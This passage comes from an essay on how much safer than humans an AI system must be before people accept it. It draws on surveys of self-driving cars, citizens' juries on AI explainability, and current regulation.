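That opinion of their own driving explains much of the demand. A driver who believes they would have 66% fewer accidents than average puts their own accident rate at 0.34 times the average. An AI that avoids 60% of accidents has 0.4 times the average rate, so to this driver it would look about 18% more dangerous than driving themselves (0.4 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 1.18), and they would turn it down even with w = 1.

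In a later experiment, Shariff and colleagues asked 1,925 people about rides with either a self-driving car or a human driver working for a company such as Uber. On average, people wanted the human to be safer than 68% of drivers and the self-driving car to be safer than 79%. They demanded more of the self-driving car, but much of the high threshold is a demand for safe drivers of any kind. Percentile ranks do not convert directly into accident rates, so these figures cannot be used to calculate w.

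### Whether a high demand is a bias

Shariff and colleagues attribute the extra demand to two biases, algorithm aversion and people's inflated opinion of their own driving. Many people plainly do overrate their driving, since the typical participant claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, yet half of all drivers must be at or below the median. In the experiment, they told a random half of the participants about this tendency. Those participants lowered their own rank from the 73rd percentile to the 61st and lowered the standard they set for human drivers, but did not detectably lower the one they set for self-driving cars.

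Shariff and colleagues take this as a sign that the demand is hard to shift. It could also mean that people's reasons for demanding more of machines had little to do with their own driving, in which case correcting a mistake about their driving should have little effect on the demand.

One possible reason is that people doubt the evidence. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi driver or a self-driving car with the average safety of all human drivers. Students found the risk less acceptable with the self-driving car. Lower trust in its driving explained the difference, but fear did not. Some students may not have believed that the car was as safe as they were told. If so, part of what looks like a high w is a higher estimate of r, and a long public safety record could lower that estimate.

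Other reasons concern values, or facts that an average leaves out. A software fault can affect every car running that software at once, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes separately. Pedestrians face risks from driverless cars they did not choose to ride in. After a crash, it may be harder to find anyone who will take responsibility. A person could weigh all of this carefully and settle on a w of 2 or 3 without making a mistake.

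Some preferences are harder to defend once their consequences are clear. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between two vaccines. The first had a 2% chance of not working. The second had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Participants preferred the first. Among 10,000 people, the first vaccine would leave 200 unprotected, while the second would leave 100 unprotected and harm one. Koehler and Gershoff call this betrayal aversion, a special dislike of harm from something that is supposed to protect us.

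Being unprotected is less bad than being harmed, because an unprotected person may never catch the disease. But a similar attitude to cars could lead to many deaths. Half of the participants in the 2019 Chinese survey hoped that self-driving cars would reduce traffic risk about a hundredfold. That is a sensible hope, but making it a condition for allowing the cars at all would rule out a car that prevented 98 of every 100 deaths.

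Someone who declines to ride in a driverless taxi gives up a benefit but leaves everyone else free to choose. A ban would make that choice for other passengers too, so it needs a stronger justification. Shariff and colleagues asked only about riding, so their results do not show how safe Americans think a car must be before a regulator should allow it.

### Who has the best claim to decide

The case for letting experts decide is that they can estimate r and that delay causes harm. Shariff and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, of when to introduce driverless cars. RAND estimated that introducing them once they were 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Some of those lives would be saved because the cars would improve faster with more experience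 on the road. But cars save lives only if people use them, and few people in the survey would have ridden in a car that was only 10% safer.

Experts' knowledge of r gives them no authority over w. Fischhoff (1994) adds in *Acceptable Risk* that experts are poor judges of what the public wants, because they meet the public irregularly and lead very different lives. Defenders of expert decisions can answer that experts do not need to guess the public's values, since they could set w at 1 and count every death equally. That is a reasonable position for road deaths, but it is still a value judgement, and it offers little help with parole, where people disagree about how to compare a wrongly refused release with a new crime.

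The public has a claim to decide because it lives with the results. People who misjudge the facts may reject systems that would have saved them, as drivers who overrate their own skill might, but their values still matter. Lay people in the studies that Slovic and colleagues reviewed could estimate yearly deaths reasonably well, and they differed from experts because they had other concerns, not because they misjudged the numbers. If people are poorly informed, a government can inform them before asking for their views.

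A majority can also be careless about a minority that bears most of the harm. A driverless system might cut total injuries from 100 to 40 but raise injuries to cyclists from 10 to 15, making r 0.4 overall but 1.5 for cyclists. Fischhoff proposes a rule that would catch this, under which a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He contrasts it with forms of cost-benefit analysis that approve a technology if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

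Taken literally, Fischhoff's rule would give every cyclist a veto, and almost every technology leaves someone worse off, so he treats the rule as a presumption. A developer whose system failed the test would have to improve the terms for the people it leaves worse off, perhaps by compensating them, or explain why it deserves an exception. Opponents of a system that passed would have to explain why it should face a stricter test. He also accepts that nobody can interview everyone about every technology, so officials would have to use samples of people to learn which trade-offs most would accept.

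The remaining possibility is for experts to estimate r and the public or its representatives to choose w. This suits the structure of the problem best, but Douglas's argument raises a difficulty. If values influence the estimate of r, experts could settle the outcome before anyone else has a say, perhaps without noticing. The adjustment for unreported crashes is small and made openly, but other adjustments may be large or hidden.

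The division can still work if experts report how r changes under different reasonable assumptions rather than a single figure. A citizen with w = 2 would then see that Waymo's taxis pass with or without the adjustment, and one with w = 4.5 would see that whether they pass depends on it. People who represent those at risk could also help choose the assumptions. The division would be imperfect, but it would show which disagreements better measurement could resolve.

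### How experts' reliability affects the choice

How much weight to give AI experts depends partly on why they are more optimistic than the public. If they are well calibrated, a regulator can use their estimate of r with some confidence, but their calibration is no reason to adopt their w, just as a surveyor who measures a house accurately gets no say in who should live there.

If experts are overconfident, the regulator should correct their estimates or wait for measurements. Suppose experts put r at 0.4, but similar systems have caused twice as much harm as experts predicted. The corrected r is 0.8. For a person with w = 2, w × r rises from 0.8 to 1.6, so they should refuse the system instead of accepting it. The correction should be specific to each use. Experts' views of driverless taxis have held up well, but they forecast that AI would speed up the programmers in METR's study, and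 it slowed them down. A single correction for expert optimism would therefore be too large for some uses and too small for others.

Experts might instead be right about the facts but have different values. If both groups agreed that r was 0.4, experts with w = 1 would accept the system and the public with w = 3 would refuse it. Teaching the public about AI would then change nothing, and the experts' preference should count for no more than anyone else's. The German survey gives some evidence against this as the main explanation, because differences in perceived risk and benefit more than accounted for the gap in how the two groups valued AI. But its questions did not separate harm done by machines from harm done by people, so nobody has yet measured w for AI experts and the public side by side.

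### What informed jurors choose

A citizens' jury gives a small group of people who roughly resemble the population several days of evidence and discussion, then asks for their judgement. This helps show what people value while reducing the effect of poor information. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two such juries in Manchester and Coventry, England. Each jury of 18 people met for five days in February 2019, questioned expert witnesses and considered whether AI should explain its decisions even if that made them less accurate.

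The jurors compared three automated systems. The first was less accurate than human experts but could explain its decisions fully, the second was as accurate as the experts and gave a partial explanation, and the third was more accurate and gave no explanation. Jurors voted on which to use for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and judging whether offenders were likely to reoffend. The table shows the votes of all 36 jurors, and how many thought it at least fairly important for people to receive an explanation.

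| Use | More accurate than experts, no explanation | As accurate, partial explanation | Less accurate, full explanation | Explanation important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 31 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 33 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 9 | 20 | 7 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 8 | 13 | 15 | 26 |

The organisers gave the three systems similar accuracy in every scenario, so the large differences between uses mostly reflect what jurors cared about in each. In medicine, they thought mainly about survival. One group compared receiving a kidney to winning a lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. In hiring, they thought there was no single right candidate and wanted applicants to learn how to do better next time. In criminal justice, they worried that the data were biased and wanted offenders to be able to discuss the decision.

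Fifteen jurors preferred an AI system for criminal justice that makes more mistakes than human experts. If its mistakes do the usual amount of harm, r is above 1, and anyone who weighs machine errors at least as heavily as human ones would reject the system under the rule at the start of this section. These jurors were willing to give up some accuracy for an explanation, and the rule cannot account for that trade-off. Some also doubted the premise, and one wrote that AI could not judge anything as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend.

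Jurors' general attitudes to AI did not predict their votes well. Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate. Yet 31 jurors voted for the most accurate system in the stroke case, including at least 18 of those 23. Either the evidence changed their minds or their discomfort did not extend to this use.

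The votes do not show that jurors would have welcomed AI in all four settings, because they had to pick one of the three systems and could not choose a human instead. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker from a stroke charity, whereas those on recruitment and criminal justice came from the side that would use the system. Hearing from an applicant whom software had rejected might have led more jurors to favour explanation. The organisers also assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, although van der Veer and colleagues point out that simple, explainable models are sometimes just as accurate.

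McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the same findings can also be read as showing that people are ambivalent, not that they clearly prefer accuracy. The kidney vote partly supports this reading. Thirty-three jurors chose the system that explains nothing, but 13 thought an explanation was at least fairly important to the patient. They gave it up because the question required them to, so a hospital should not conclude from the vote that patients don't want one.

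Doctors may care about explanations more than patients do. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians, 88% of whom preferred AI that could explain its output. But the survey did not ask them to trade accuracy for explanations, so doctors and patients may differ less than they appear to. Doctors also have their own reason to want explanations, because they may have to answer for decisions that follow an AI's advice. Some jurors had a related fear that doctors would come to rely too much on AI and lose their skills.

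The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees information rights in the UK, and the Alan Turing Institute drew on the juries when they wrote guidance for organisations that use AI. Under the guidance, the explanation an organisation gives should depend on the setting and the effect on the people concerned. This is a modest example of dividing the work, in which witnesses supplied the facts, jurors supplied the values and a regulator turned both into advice.

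### Who decides at present

Developers usually set the first threshold, because they choose when to offer a product. In 2019, Uber's self-driving division asked RAND to help it understand how to establish that automated vehicles are acceptably safe, and which approaches appeal to which groups, according to RAND's *Safe Enough*. Koopman, an engineer who works on driverless car safety, treated the governance of deployment as the leading ethical issue in a 2023 talk, *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*. He asked who decides what is safe enough, what data they use, and whether following safety standards should remain optional.

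Regulators add requirements that differ by sector, and they do not always compare AI with people. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared most AI tools for reading scans by asking whether they are as safe and effective as a device already on the market. A tool can therefore be cleared without anyone having compared its performance with a doctor's.

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as some forms of social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or assists judges. Its rules for high-risk systems require an "appropriate" level of accuracy and for any remaining risk to be acceptable, but set no general figure for either. The legislators decided which uses need the most care, and left developers, standards bodies and regulators to make much of the judgement about whether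 a system is good enough.

Many people distrust the institutions that now make these judgements. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, 62% of the public and 53% of AI experts had little or no confidence in the government's regulation of AI, and 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in companies' use of it. About six in ten members of the public and 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Majorities of both Democrats (64%) and Republicans (55%) shared this worry.

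These answers predate the US election of November 2024, and confidence may have changed since. Companies show little sign of having won the public over. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that surveys in Europe and the United States found distrust of both the technology and the executives who promote it.

Only 14% of the public and 23% of experts in the American survey thought they had a great deal or quite a bit of control over whether AI is used in their lives. Experts were more likely to be comfortable with the control they had (38%, against 19% of the public). A quarter of the public were not sure how much control they wanted.

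Someone who distrusts both companies and the government has little reason to accept an estimate of r from either. Public records such as Waymo's crash data can partly make up for this, because independent researchers can recalculate the result under their own assumptions. Employers and lenders who use AI to reject applicants rarely have such records, so they can declare a system good enough even when nobody, including them, knows r.
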